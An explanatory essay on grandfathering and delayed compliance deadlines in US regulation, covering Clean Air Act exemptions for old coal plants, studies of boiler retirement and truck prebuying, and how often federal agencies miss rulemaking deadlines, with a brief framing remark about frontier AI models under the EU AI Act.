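# Grandfathering and postponed deadlines in technology regulation, and what they imply for frontier AI models

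## What is grandfathering, and why do lawmakers exempt what already exists?

Grandfathering exempts things that existed before a set date from a new rule, or holds them to a weaker one. For example, a town that requires new houses to stand 50 feet from the road will usually let an existing house remain at 30 feet. Grandfathering is used in many areas of American law. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) lists pollution control, zoning, building codes, professional licences, gun ownership and wills.

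Economists also use the term vintage-differentiated regulation for rules whose strictness depends on when the regulated thing entered use. Grandfathering is the most common form, according to *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005). In another form, the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act rewarded owners who adopted early with a less strict nitrogen-oxide standard.

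Lawmakers can also soften a new rule by postponing it. Grandfathering exempts only things that already exist, whereas a later deadline usually spares new ones too.

Both practices now matter for artificial intelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. A general-purpose AI model, as the EU AI Act uses the term, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. A legacy model is one that came out before a rule's cut-off date and is still available or in use. Article 111 of the EU Act deals with some legacy models separately.

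### The parts of a transition

A new rule takes hold in steps. Take an invented law on factory smoke filters:

| Step | What it means | In the invented law |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The legislature passes the law | March 2030 |
| Rulemaking deadline | The regulator must issue the detailed rule | March 2031 |
| Cut-off date | Separates exempt items from those under the full rule | January 2032: factories already running may keep their old filters |
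| Compliance deadline | Firms under the full rule must meet it | July 2032: every newer factory must have the new filter |
| Enforcement date | The regulator may start to penalise breaches | January 2033 |
| Modification trigger | The degree of change at which an exempt item counts as new | Any rebuilding that costs more than half the factory's value |
| End of the exemption | The remaining old items come under the full rule | January 2042 |

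Real laws change this order and leave parts out. Massachusetts protects buildings that were lawful before the first published notice of a hearing on a zoning change. Because that cut-off comes before adoption, developers have little time to rush up a building under the old rule. Zoning exemptions usually have no end date, and neither does the Clean Air Act's exemption for old power plants.

The modifications that end an exemption also vary. Many zoning ordinances withdraw it once alterations cost more than half the building's value. New Source Review is the Clean Air Act programme that imposes strict controls on new or substantially modified plants. An old plant loses its exemption from these controls if a major modification significantly raises its emissions, but routine maintenance does not count. Courts have struggled to decide what counts as "routine". *What's Old Is New* (Hsu, 2006)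 describes one court that looked at whether the company had booked the work as a capital expense and another that looked at what was normal in the industry.

A regulator's deadline to write a rule is separate from a firm's deadline to obey it, and the gap between them can be very long. In 1972 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for power plants' cooling-water intakes because the intakes kill marine life. The agency did so in 2004, as Oren (2016) recounts in *Struggling for Context*. For the 32 years in between, power plants had no national intake standard, and states decided case by case.

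### Three reasons for sparing the old

Fitting new equipment to an old plant usually costs more than including it in the design of a new one. Hsu cites an estimate that a full set of pollution controls raises the capital cost of a new 600-megawatt coal plant by about 25 percent, from roughly $600 million to $750 million, and thinks the same controls would almost certainly cost more on an existing plant. Stavins accepts that exemptions can save money in this way but calls it a short-term view. When a law burdens only new equipment, owners have a reason to keep the old equipment running. This tendency is known as new source bias, and economists have since measured it.

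Owners also argue that they built under the old rules and that a government should not change those rules afterward. The argument is intuitively appealing, but as Hsu points out, nobody can reliably tell an owner who honestly expected stable rules from one who saw the new law coming and rushed to build before it took effect. It also fails to account for people who had planned a plant but not started building it, who must meet the full rule while competing with exempt owners.

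Existing owners are also more likely than future buyers to oppose a rule that affects them. California car owners successfully fought proposals in the 1960s to make them retrofit their vehicles. People who will buy a car in five years have no association to represent them, and most don't yet know they will buy one. Stavins adds that legislators care a good deal about who bears the costs. If a rule closes a factory, the workers who lose their jobs know it, while those who might get jobs at its replacement can't yet be sure. The cost of a filter is also much harder to see when it is included in the price of a new plant than when it appears on a bill for retrofitting an old one.

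### How a strict rule can suit the firms under it

The fact that owners are organised explains why firms resist rules that apply to themselves, but not why an industry would sometimes prefer regulation to none. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) offer one possible explanation in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*.

When many identical firms compete openly, the price equals their average cost, so none of them earns more than a normal return. If the government then limits how much each firm may pollute, and firms can meet the limit only by producing less, total output falls and the price rises. Unless the limit is very severe, the new price is above average cost, and every firm earns a rent, which is profit beyond what competition would have allowed. In a hypothetical example, a product that cost $10 to make and sold for $10 might now cost $11 and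 sell for $13.

That $2 attracts new firms, whose extra output would eventually compete it away, so the rent lasts only if entry is costly. A law could forbid entry, but making entry expensive is politically easier, and a stricter pollution standard for new plants does that. Environmental groups often support such standards too, because the standards represent at least symbolic progress. Established firms, environmentalists and legislators with old factories in their districts can therefore all back the same two-tier law for different reasons.

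The assumption that firms can only cut output is unrealistic, since they can also install cleaner equipment. Rents can still arise when firms have that option, depending on how strict the standard is and how costs rise with output. Among established firms, those with no plans to expand gain the most, because the barrier also stops their existing rivals from building new plants.

It is uncertain how much of this happens in practice, and Keohane and colleagues say that no conclusive empirical test exists. They cite one stock-market study that found federal limits on cotton dust raised the value of cotton producers, as the theory predicts, but a more comprehensive study found the opposite. Legislators with a paper producer in their district voted against water-pollution controls whether or not that producer stood to gain an advantage over its competitors, which does not fit the theory well.

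A better example is the US aviation regulator's proposal in the mid-1980s to let airlines trade take-off and landing slots at busy airports, with existing holders keeping most of theirs. (Giving permits free to current users is a related sense of "grandfathering".) The large airlines supported the proposal. Small airlines that hoped to grow wanted a large share of the slots auctioned or allocated by lottery. This only shows incumbents defending an advantage they already held, and is weaker evidence that firms seek regulation to create one.

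### Should firms have seen it coming?

Two Harvard law professors differ on whether exemptions are a good idea, which is a separate question from why they are popular. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about future law is much like any other business uncertainty, and that markets generally handle it more efficiently than government relief does.

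In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) compares relief from legal change to compensation for flood victims. If the government compensates flood victims, people build too much on flood plains, because somebody else bears part of the loss. Relief from legal change has the same effect when firms expect it. A company that suspects its product may be dangerous should invest less the likelier the danger is, and it will if it expects to bear the whole cost of a ban. If it expects an exemption for existing producers, it will invest too much. Kaplow also considers it circular to justify relief by saying that firms relied on it. Firms can count on relief only where it is the norm, so a government cannot use their expectations to decide whether it should be.

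Kaplow treats exemptions, delays and phase-ins as ways of giving the same relief. Grandfathering is worse than paying compensation, because it lets existing producers carry on, while compensation lets the ban take effect. Delay is worse still, because it also spares new producers, who may rush to invest before the rule takes effect. If lawmakers must give relief, a slightly weaker rule now is often better than the full rule later. The last tenth of a well-chosen standard tends to add little net benefit, so giving it up loses much less than a tenth of the total, whereas a delay that grants the same relief loses roughly a tenth.

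All this assumes that the new rule is good and that firms know the government's transition policy in advance and believe it. If the rule is harmful, relief from it does good. Kaplow states both assumptions explicitly. He says he meant his 1986 article as a framework for analysis, and that some careless phrasing helped people read it as something stronger.

Shavell begins with the equipment. A factory that installed a decent smoke filter five years ago already prevents much of the harm, so a better filter would add only the difference, at the price of a whole new filter. A new factory gets the full benefit for the same money. It can therefore be right to demand the better filter from the new factory and leave the old one alone. Taken together, Shavell's conditions say that an exemption is worthwhile when

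*cost of the new device + cost of switching over − upkeep of the old device − resale value of the old device > reduction in expected harm.*

Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. Shavell's worked examples show how easily the answer flips:

| Situation of the old plant | Net cost of switching | Reduction in expected harm | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
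| Damage of $700,000; a $20,000 device cuts the risk from 7% to 5% | $20,000 | $14,000 | Exempt |
| The same, but the old device needs $9,000 of upkeep | $11,000 | $14,000 | Replace |
| As in the top row, but the old device would sell for $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | Replace |
| Damage of $900,000; a $22,000 device cuts the risk from 7% to 4% | $22,000 | $27,000 | Replace |
| The same, plus $8,000 to switch over | $30,000 | $27,000 | Exempt |
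| The same, but during a renovation that cuts the switching cost to $1,000 | $23,000 | $27,000 | Replace |

Modification triggers exist because of cases like the renovation in the bottom row, where a factory that has already stopped work to rebuild can fit a new device cheaply. Regulators can rarely observe switching costs, so they use the size of the renovation as a rough proxy. Shavell formally derives the drawback that some owners will keep their renovations just below the threshold.

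Shavell limits the argument to lasting precautions, such as a filter that works for years. A firm can quickly change how often it inspects its tanks, so there is no case for exempting it from a new inspection rule. The argument also applies only where the law prescribes a standard. Shavell and Kaplow agree that if a firm must pay for whatever harm it causes, through strict liability or a pollution tax, it will replace its filter when that is worth doing, and an exemption only weakens its incentive to do so.

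They disagree about standards. Shavell says that a sensible regulator exempts a firm only where replacing its filter would waste money, so the exemption blocks no desirable change. The exemption also can't distort what firms do beforehand, because the regulator already prescribes the filter they install.

This argument seems persuasive for a factory that complied with an earlier standard. It is much less persuasive where no earlier standard existed, which Shavell notes is often the case when lawmakers grant exemptions. A factory with no filter gets the full benefit of a new one, so only the cost of switching can justify exempting it. Its owner also chose freely at the start and, as Kaplow points out, might have chosen better without the prospect of an exemption.

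They also differ about insurance. Kaplow relies on private markets to spread the risk of new laws. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, answers that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable because a new law affects many firms at once, and concludes that new standards should be somewhat milder than otherwise. This argument is stronger for a family business than for the large companies on which much regulation falls, whose many shareholders already spread the risk among them.

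Even Shavell's more favourable theory supports making only one of the two best-known American exemptions permanent. Moving a house back from the road costs at least tens of thousands of dollars, and the benefit is mostly a nicer view. Neither the cost nor the benefit changes much over time, so a permanent exemption is reasonable. An old power plant costs more to maintain every year, while pollution controls improve and the known harm from pollution has grown. Shavell would put a time limit on that exemption or continue it only if the evidence supported doing so.

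### Did the exemption buy the 1970 Clean Air Act?

A more practical defence of grandfathering is that the law would not pass without the exemption, and a flawed law is better than none. The usual test case is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set federal emission standards for new power plants but no comparable standards for existing ones.

Richard Revesz, a law professor, and Jack Lienke, an attorney, call this the Act's tragic flaw. In a panel discussion published as *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016), Revesz said that an exemption helps to win the support of existing plants' owners, "or at least to blunt the opposition". There also seemed little point in fighting over many of the plants, because they were nearing the end of what people then took to be a 30-year life. William Bumpers, a lawyer who represented owners of coal plants, said on the same panel that demanding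 controls on every major source at once would have been politically impossible in 1970, and an economic disaster.

Lienke was not convinced that Congress had no choice. Two years later it passed the Clean Water Act, which covered existing sources. They first had to meet a fairly lenient standard, "best practicable technology", and seven years later a stricter one, "best available technology", which was much closer to what new sources faced. Lienke asked why Congress could not have done the same for air.

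Oren, a law professor at Rutgers, replied that the comparison is poor. By 1972 a federal permit programme already covered existing dischargers of water pollution because of two Supreme Court decisions, so Congress was building on controls that were in place. Congress had also tried and failed to regulate water by setting goals for its quality. A 1967 law based on regional air-quality standards had achieved little too, but Oren blames federal and state inaction. Oren argues that uniform national standards could still work for air because air is alike everywhere, whereas water may be salty, brackish or fresh.

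Oren also doubts that Congress thought it was exempting old plants. The 1970 Act centered on national limits on outdoor air pollution. States had to meet these limits with whatever controls were necessary, and had three years to meet the health-based ones. A Senate report said that existing sources should meet the law's standard or shut down. The extra rules for new plants were meant to stop industry from moving to regions where the air was still clean and the local limits were easy to meet, a concern that did not apply to existing plants.

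Lienke reported a similar recollection from Leon Billings, who helped draft the Act as an aide to its main author, Senator Edmund Muskie. But the air-quality limits did not work as planned. Some states lacked the money or the will to enforce them, and some plants built very tall chimneys that sent their pollution to the next state. In 2010, about 40 percent of Americans still lived in an area that failed at least one of the limits.

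So the exemption may have been less of a political bargain than Revesz suggests, but politics still played a part, and Oren supplies the best evidence. The chairmen of the responsible committees in both the Senate and the House came from West Virginia, a coal state, and Oren finds it hard to imagine the Senate chairman accepting direct controls on existing plants. That is a reasonable inference from who held power, but none of these writers points to a vote, threat or offer that depended on the exemption.

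The evidence supports a narrower claim that strict federal controls on old plants would have been hard to pass in 1970, and that Congress had some reason to believe it could manage without them. A permanent exemption was not necessarily the only alternative. Lienke suggested a lenient standard that tightened over time, or an end date for the exemption, and Bumpers's objection to controlling everything at once doesn't apply to either.

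It is also hard to know how much better the results would have been without grandfathering. William Rosenberg, who ran the EPA's air office under the first President Bush, told the panel that the Act had worked very well with grandfathering, except on carbon dioxide, because later laws and regulations kept adding to it. Oren thinks utilities would have used their influence to weaken standards for existing plants even if Congress had required such standards, and cites the 32-year wait for the cooling-water rule as an example.

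However, that influence came partly from the exemption. By Hsu's figures, the exemption was worth at least $150 million to the owner of a single large coal plant. Revesz describes how owners then pressed for a broader definition of routine maintenance so that they could keep the exemption longer.

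## How does an exemption for old equipment change what its owners do?

The owner of an exempt power plant cannot transfer the exemption to a new plant, and loses it by closing the old one. Economists have long predicted that owners would therefore keep exempt equipment longer, and most studies have found that they do. The effect on pollution is harder to establish, partly because it depends on what would have replaced the old equipment.

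### When does it pay to replace a machine?

Machines cost more to run as they wear out. An owner who wants to keep costs down will replace a machine when its yearly running cost reaches the yearly cost of a new one, including the new machine's purchase price spread over its life.

Suppose a new machine costs 100 a year and the old one costs 60 + 4t in year t. The owner keeps the old machine until year 10, when its cost reaches 100, and then replaces it. Now suppose a rule adds 20 a year to the cost of any new machine and exempts the old one. A replacement now costs 120 a year, so the owner keeps the old machine until year 15.

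Suppose also that the old machine emits 10 units of pollution a year, an unregulated new one 4, and a regulated new one 2. Because of the rule, the owner keeps the old machine for five extra years, and each year it emits 6 more units than an unregulated replacement would have. That adds up to 30 extra units by year 15. From then on the rule saves only 2 units a year, so the savings don't offset the extra pollution until year 30. By then the owner has also paid about 350 more than with no rule.

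The same arithmetic gives the total pollution under some other rules:

| Rule | Owner replaces the old machine in | Total by year 15 | Total by year 30 | Total by year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Year 10 | 120 | 180 | 220 |
| Adds 20 a year to new machines only | Year 15 | 150 | 180 | 200 |
| Adds 40 a year to new machines only, which then emit 1 | Year 20 | 150 | 210 | 220 |
| Adds 20 a year to old and new machines alike | Year 10 | 110 | 140 | 160 |

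The stricter rule does worse than the milder one for decades, and does not catch up with having no rule until year 40. Charging the old machine's owner the same 20 a year brings its replacement back to year 10, even if the money doesn't make the machine any cleaner, because the cost gap between old and new machines is then the same as without the rule.

In Stavins's more general version, M is the price of a new machine, NR is the net revenue it earns each year, and C(t) is its maintenance cost at age t. Competition holds NR at the level where a new machine just earns back M, and owners scrap a machine at the age T at which C(T) = NR. If a rule raises M, nobody buys a new machine until NR has risen too. Owners of exempt machines also earn the higher NR, so they can afford to maintain their machines for longer.

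By this reasoning, exemptions do the most harm where equipment lasts a long time and new versions are much cleaner than old ones. Power plants and buildings last for decades. Cars wear out sooner, although Stavins noted in 2005 that their average life had nearly doubled in 25 years.

### Cars and factories

Owners usually decide whether to repair or scrap a car when something breaks. They scrap it if the repair would cost more than the difference between the car's value in working order and its scrap value. Stricter standards make new cars more expensive, so some buyers turn to used ones. This raises used car prices and makes more repairs worthwhile.

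In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated this effect for the 1981 American standards for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides from new cars. He combined his own estimates of how strongly sales and scrappage respond to prices with a separate estimate of how much the standards added to the cost of a new car. Stavins reports that, in his calculation, new-car sales fell by 2 to 5 percent over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1 percent over the first four years and hydrocarbon emissions by up to 2 percent, while nitrogen oxides fell throughout. After six years all three were lower than they would have been without the standards, and by 1990 carbon monoxide was 4.5 percent lower and hydrocarbons 15 percent lower.

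Because Gruenspecht published in 1982, most of these figures are model forecasts. They show a small, temporary increase in emissions followed by a much larger reduction. Gruenspecht also considered paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars, and found that this would have reduced emissions more than the standards alone.

Economists now call the extra life of used cars the Gruenspecht effect, and have since measured it with better data. *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2015) found that owners scrap about 0.7 percent fewer cars when used-car values rise by 1 percent. It calculated that this effect cancels 13 to 16 percent of the fuel savings expected from efficiency standards.

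The evidence on factories is more mixed. Becker and Henderson (2000) studied several American industries between 1963 and 1992. According to Stavins, they found that tougher rules for new plants reduced the number of openings, and that in organic industrial chemicals the exemption kept otherwise unprofitable plants in business, which slowed the improvement in air quality. They compared places with stricter and looser local rules. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) point out in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* that the study did not focus on New Source Review itself. Levinson (1999), cited by Heutel (2010) in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, compared commercial printing and paint manufacturing in states with and without exemptions and found no significant difference in the age of equipment.

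### How long did exempt coal boilers last?

New Source Review dates from 1977, when Congress tightened the rules for new plants. Large new coal boilers already had to keep their sulphur dioxide emissions below 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units of heat. Now they also had to remove 70 to 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust, which in practice required a scrubber.

*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites EPA estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. Applicants for a permit to build a new coal boiler waited 496 days on average between 2002 and 2014. Owners of exempt boilers avoided both the expense and the wait, though they still had to meet any limits their state imposed.

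More than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. Congress had expected owners to retire the old boilers without being forced to. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee said at a hearing that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years.

That alone does not show that the exemption kept them open, since people may have underestimated how long boilers last. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same research, estimates that the exemption made a boiler 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in a given year, a 60 percent reduction. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours (48 days) a year.

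The two retirement figures imply that the yearly retirement rate fell from about 4 percent to about 1.6 percent. After ten years at those rates, 66 out of 100 boilers would still be running without the exemption, and 85 with it.

The extra hours probably arise because utilities generally run their cheapest plants first. A scrubber costs money to operate and uses some of the plant's own electricity, so a clean new plant can stand idle while a dirty old one runs. Stavins cites Stanton (1993), who found that utilities used plants under the new rules less than exempt ones.

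### How do the researchers know it was the exemption?

In the raw data, exempt boilers ran less and retired more often than regulated ones. But they were also older and smaller, so a simple comparison would have given the wrong answer about the exemption's effect. Bialek and colleagues had to separate that effect from the effect of age.

In their 2022 working paper, they followed 1,238 boilers at 429 plants between 1985 and 2017, and 542 of the boilers retired during that time. They adjusted for each boiler's age and size, the growth in local electricity demand, the price of gas relative to coal, and lasting differences between states.

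The law's cut-off date also varied with the type of boiler. It was September 1978 for large utility boilers, but large commercial and industrial boilers did not face the full rule until 1986, and smaller ones until 1989. Some boilers that started up in the 1980s were therefore exempt while others were regulated, which made it easier to separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of age.

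The researchers also compiled state sulphur limits going back to the 1970s from old administrative codes and EPA files. An exemption from the federal rule is worth less in a state with strict limits of its own, so if the exemption was keeping boilers open, its effect should have been weaker in those states. They found that it was. This is some of the most persuasive evidence in the working paper, because age alone would not produce that pattern.

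Another difficulty was that owners choose their coal. An owner who expects to close a boiler soon may buy low-sulphur coal to avoid paying for a scrubber, which could make it look as if low-sulphur coal causes closures. Bialek and colleagues therefore predicted the sulphur content of each boiler's coal from the coal mined nearby, which the owner could not choose.

Owners might have rushed to begin construction before the cut-off date, and the researchers lacked the construction dates to rule this out. They consider it unlikely because coal boilers take so long to plan and approve. Many boilers also lost their exemption later, when federal investigations between 1999 and 2015 led to settlements covering 275 of them. The researchers still counted these as exempt, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

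The main weakness of the estimate is still that the exempt boilers are older than the others. Bialek and colleagues argue that this also makes their estimate too low, because newer boilers are more efficient and their owners have more reason to keep them. But the effects were smaller when they looked only at boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994. They suggest that misclassified boilers near the cut-off could explain this, but it could also mean that the full sample overstates the effect.

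Other evidence makes it less likely that the method accounts for the whole result. Bialek and colleagues cite Coysh and colleagues (2020), who compared countries and found that coal plants retire later where the rules favour old plants more. In their 2006 draft, Bushnell and Wolfram found that plants in strictly regulated parts of the United States were, if anything, more likely to retire than others, but much less so if the surrounding areas were also strict. In that case, an owner can't avoid the cost of the new rules by building the replacement a few counties away.

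The cost to society is much less certain than the effect on retirement. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues put the damage from the additional sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The 2022 working paper estimated about $65 billion for 1998, even though it found smaller effects on retirement and running hours. It multiplied the damage from one more ton of sulphur dioxide by well over a million tons, a method that Bialek and colleagues warned would tend to overstate the total.

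### Did the delay make the air dirtier?

In the worked example, the delay raises pollution because even an unregulated new machine is much cleaner than the old one, but real replacements were not always that much cleaner.

Two studies of electricity generation found that stricter regulation delayed the replacement of old plants, but they reached different conclusions about the delay's effect on the environment. Both measured strictness by what each state spent on managing air quality. As Stavins reports, Maloney and Brady (1988) found less investment in new plants where regulation was stricter, and concluded that the delay had harmed the environment. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) found that regulation raised the average age of plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but for the most part they found no significant effect of age on emissions.

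One possible reason, according to Stavins, is that coal plants' fuel efficiency rose steadily during the 1960s but stopped improving in the 1970s, and may have fallen in some new units. If more efficient plants emit less, an old plant of that period was not necessarily dirtier than its replacement would have been.

Heutel offers another explanation, based on a model of about 1,800 boilers a year between 1985 and 1995. At the start, 87 percent of them were exempt from the 1970 standards for new plants. Each year, the owner in the model decides whether to replace the boiler with one that burns coal or one that burns oil or gas. Owners of coal boilers can also add a scrubber or switch to cleaner coal. Heutel fitted the model to what owners had done, then used it to simulate changes in the law.

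When Heutel simulated weaker standards for new boilers, owners built more of them, as the theory of new source bias predicts. But emissions rose, because much of the investment that strict standards had discouraged was in coal-burning boilers. In a simulation that instead ended all the exemptions in 1985, emissions in 1995 were 60 percent lower than under the actual law.

The model is limited because it treats the standards as a tax on the emissions from each unit of fuel and leaves out any new technology that a tougher law might have encouraged. Still, it helps explain why the studies seem to disagree. Gruenspecht found that, for a few years, a rule for new equipment can be worse than no rule. Heutel's results and those of Nelson and colleagues suggest that this did not generally happen with power plants. The large damage estimates for coal boilers come from comparing the exemption with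 a rule that also covers old plants. An exemption can leave pollution much higher than such a rule would have, even if the law as a whole made the air cleaner.

Exemptions can also make each ton of pollution more expensive to prevent. Stavins describes the case of combined heat and power systems, which generate electricity and use the waste heat on site. A new system with a gas turbine is already clean, but New Source Review can require further controls that remove very little pollution. Swift (2000) put the cost of these controls at more than $25,000 per ton, 25 to 75 times the cost of the same reduction at an existing source.

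### Why might an owner avoid improving an old plant?

Without a modification trigger, owners could rebuild an exempt plant piece by piece and keep the exemption forever. A Duke Energy representative admitted in a case against the company that by the late 1980s some of its exempt plants were often or always out of service. According to Bialek and colleagues, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers between 1988 and 2000, even though this cost several times as much as the entire generating unit had originally.

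But a trigger can also discourage useful improvements. In the worked example, the old machine costs 108 to run in year 12. An overhaul that costs 5 a year and saves 15 would be worth doing. If the overhaul also ended the exemption, adding 20 a year for pollution controls, the owner would leave the machine as it was.

Efficiency improvements are a particular problem. A plant that gets more electricity from each ton of coal is cheaper to run, so its owner will probably run it more. As Stavins explains, the plant's expected emissions may then rise enough to trigger New Source Review, even if emissions in the region fall because other plants run less.

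Detroit Edison met this difficulty in 2000, when it wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would have made two generating units more efficient and reliable. An EPA regional administrator ruled that this was a major modification. To comply, the company eventually agreed to hold the plant's output to its earlier level, giving up part of the benefit.

For most of the programme's first two decades, the EPA rarely enforced the trigger. In 1998 the agency signalled that it would enforce it more strictly, and in November 1999 the government began suing utilities over modifications they had made up to 20 years earlier. By the end of 2000 its cases covered 46 plants. The utilities faced large potential penalties, and one of them, Cinergy, agreed to spend $1.4 billion on pollution controls and pay $8.5 million in fines.

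The sudden change let economists see what owners do when they expect enforcement. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that owners invested less in plants that stood to lose their exemptions, but found no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions. The 2006 draft compared these plants with plants that already had scrubbers, because those had little to lose from a lawsuit.

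The utilities' complaints therefore had some basis, but the evidence does not support the strongest of them. The National Coal Council called New Source Review "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units". If that were right, the plants at risk should have become less fuel-efficient than the plants with scrubbers, and the 2006 draft found no sign of this. A few years may have been too short for lower investment to show up in fuel efficiency.

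Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, studied the same crackdown and did find an effect on emissions. They predicted which plants owners would have expected the EPA to sue. The most likely targets had made large investments and increased their emissions over the previous 15 years. They tracked monthly emissions from 1996 to 2000 at the oldest and dirtiest plants. Just before the lawsuits, emissions fell by about 10 percent more at plants whose predicted risk was one standard deviation higher. At the plants the government sued, emissions fell by 18 percent on average.

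The two results are compatible because the researchers compared different plants. Keohane and colleagues restricted their sample to old, dirty plants and ranked them by their risk of a lawsuit, which makes a response easier to detect. They also found that plants with lower emissions were less likely to be sued, so owners had a good reason to cut emissions. But the owners were responding to the threat of enforcement, more than 20 years after Congress created the programme.

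### Buying ahead of the cut-off date

An exemption can also change what people do before a rule takes effect. If everything sold before the cut-off date is exempt, buyers have a reason to buy early.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, studied American sales of the heaviest class of road truck around 2007, when the EPA introduced its most significant truck emission standards in 25 years. Using data from 1991 to 2015, they predicted monthly sales from the oil price, the size of the economy and the time of year, then compared the predictions with actual sales. Buyers bought several thousand more trucks than predicted in each of the months before the standards took effect, and about the same number fewer than predicted in each of the months after.

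The near-symmetry suggests that buyers mostly changed the timing of purchases they would have made anyway. Comparing sales just before and just after the date would therefore greatly exaggerate the lasting effect of the standards.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins conclude that buying early could raise or lower pollution overall, depending on which of two effects is larger. Early buyers retire their oldest and dirtiest trucks sooner, which is the opposite of what happened with coal boilers. But the trucks they buy meet only the old standard and will stay on the road for years.

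Something similar had happened a few years earlier, when the EPA brought forward its 2004 diesel standards. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that manufacturers in the United States and Canada built 20 to 23 percent more heavy trucks in the six months before the new compliance deadline. Some of the increase may have been a response to other uncertainties.

Estimates of the size of the 2007 rush vary. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reported that industry analysts put it at around 55,000 trucks. A paper from the dealers' association NADA cites a survey that put it at 104,077, but dealers had an interest in showing that the standards were disruptive.

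The consultancy ERM (2022) disputed the usual account of early buying after examining four sets of engine standards between 2004 and 2014. It found no evidence that early buying had affected employment in truck manufacturing. Kenny Vieth, an analyst at ACT Research, dismissed the study as nonsense in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says 'No Evidence' of Truck Prebuys* (2022). Employment is a poor test of whether buyers rushed, because a factory can build more trucks for a few months by using overtime instead of hiring. Monthly sales figures are more direct evidence and show a clear spike.

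A rush of this kind can happen only when people can order and receive the product within months. Coal boilers take years to plan and build, so the researchers who studied them worried less about a rush. For products that people can buy quickly, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in the standard, or giving credit to firms that comply early, so that the price does not jump on a single day.

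## How often are regulatory deadlines missed or moved?

American federal agencies miss roughly half of the deadlines Congress sets for them to write rules. There is much less evidence on how often firms get extra time to comply.

### How many rules are late?

*Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley 2015), a paper for the R Street Institute think tank, has the broadest count, covering 1995 to 2014. Its data come from the Unified Agenda, a public list of the rules that agencies are working on. Of about 4,320 statutory deadlines, 2,684 had dates clear enough to check, and agencies had met 47.4 percent of those 2,684. They met 46.0 percent of the deadlines where a law directly ordered a specific rule, and 50.6 percent of the others, such as those for periodic reviews and replies to petitions.

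Atherley resolved unclear cases in the agencies' favor, counting a temporary rule as a finished one. If an agency recorded only the month, Atherley assumed that the action came on the 1st and the deadline on the 15th. But the agencies supplied the dates themselves, and the analysis leaves out more than a third of the deadlines for lack of usable information. If rules that were never issued are more likely to lack dates, the agencies' true record is worse than the analysis shows.

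Legal scholars still cite this count of more than 1,400 missed deadlines (Mastrodimos 2023; Sylvester 2024). Sylvester describes these as over half of the deadlines that Congress imposed in the period, but that share applies only to the deadlines that Atherley could check.

The share of deadlines met varied widely by year and by agency. Agencies met more than 70 percent of the deadlines that fell in 2000 but less than 35 percent of those in 2011, although the two years had similar numbers of deadlines (188 and 180). The 2011 deadlines came largely from two new laws, the Affordable Care Act on health insurance and the Dodd-Frank Act on finance, which required hundreds of complicated rules. The departments of Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security each met about 40 percent of their deadlines over the whole period, while the EPA met 64.5 percent.

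Many of the deadlines were never realistic. Congress often gives agencies less than two years to complete a rule, but they take 500 to 600 days on average just to finalise one they have already proposed. Agencies also face few consequences for missing a deadline, as Washington Monthly points out.

Courts sometimes set deadlines too, usually after someone sues an agency for being late. Agencies met nearly 80 percent of just under 600 such deadlines. More than 500 of these applied to the EPA and the Interior Department, which also had the best records on statutory deadlines, so comparing the overall rates for court-set and statutory deadlines exaggerates the difference a court makes. But the EPA met nearly 90 percent of its court-set deadlines, well above its rate for deadlines set by Congress.

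### The Clean Air Act counts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a much worse record under a single law, the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. GAO's *Air Pollution* (2000) reports that by February 2000 the EPA had completed 247 required actions that had deadlines, 198 of them (80 percent) late. Another six were overdue.

Five years later, GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2005) returned to three parts of the law, which together contained 338 requirements whose deadlines had passed. The EPA had met 37 on time and 256 late, and had not yet met 45. For those met late, the average delay was 24 months for general air quality, 25 months for hazardous pollutants and 15 months for acid rain. Ninety-four were more than two years late. These averages leave out the 45 unmet requirements, so they understate the eventual delays.

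EPA officials told GAO that consulting industry and environmental groups took time, that the amendments had created too many duties to handle at once, and that lawsuits over earlier rules occupied the staff who should have been writing new ones. The agency had also put aside fifteen overdue rules to limit fumes from products such as cleaning solvents and spray paints so that it could work on hazardous pollutants. It said many states had written their own rules for these products in the meantime.

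The EPA met 64.5 percent of its deadlines by one count and 11 percent by another, probably mostly because the counts covered different sets of deadlines. GAO counted every requirement with a deadline in three parts of one very demanding law and checked the list with EPA officials. Atherley covered all of the agency's statutes, but only the deadlines that appeared in the Unified Agenda with usable dates.

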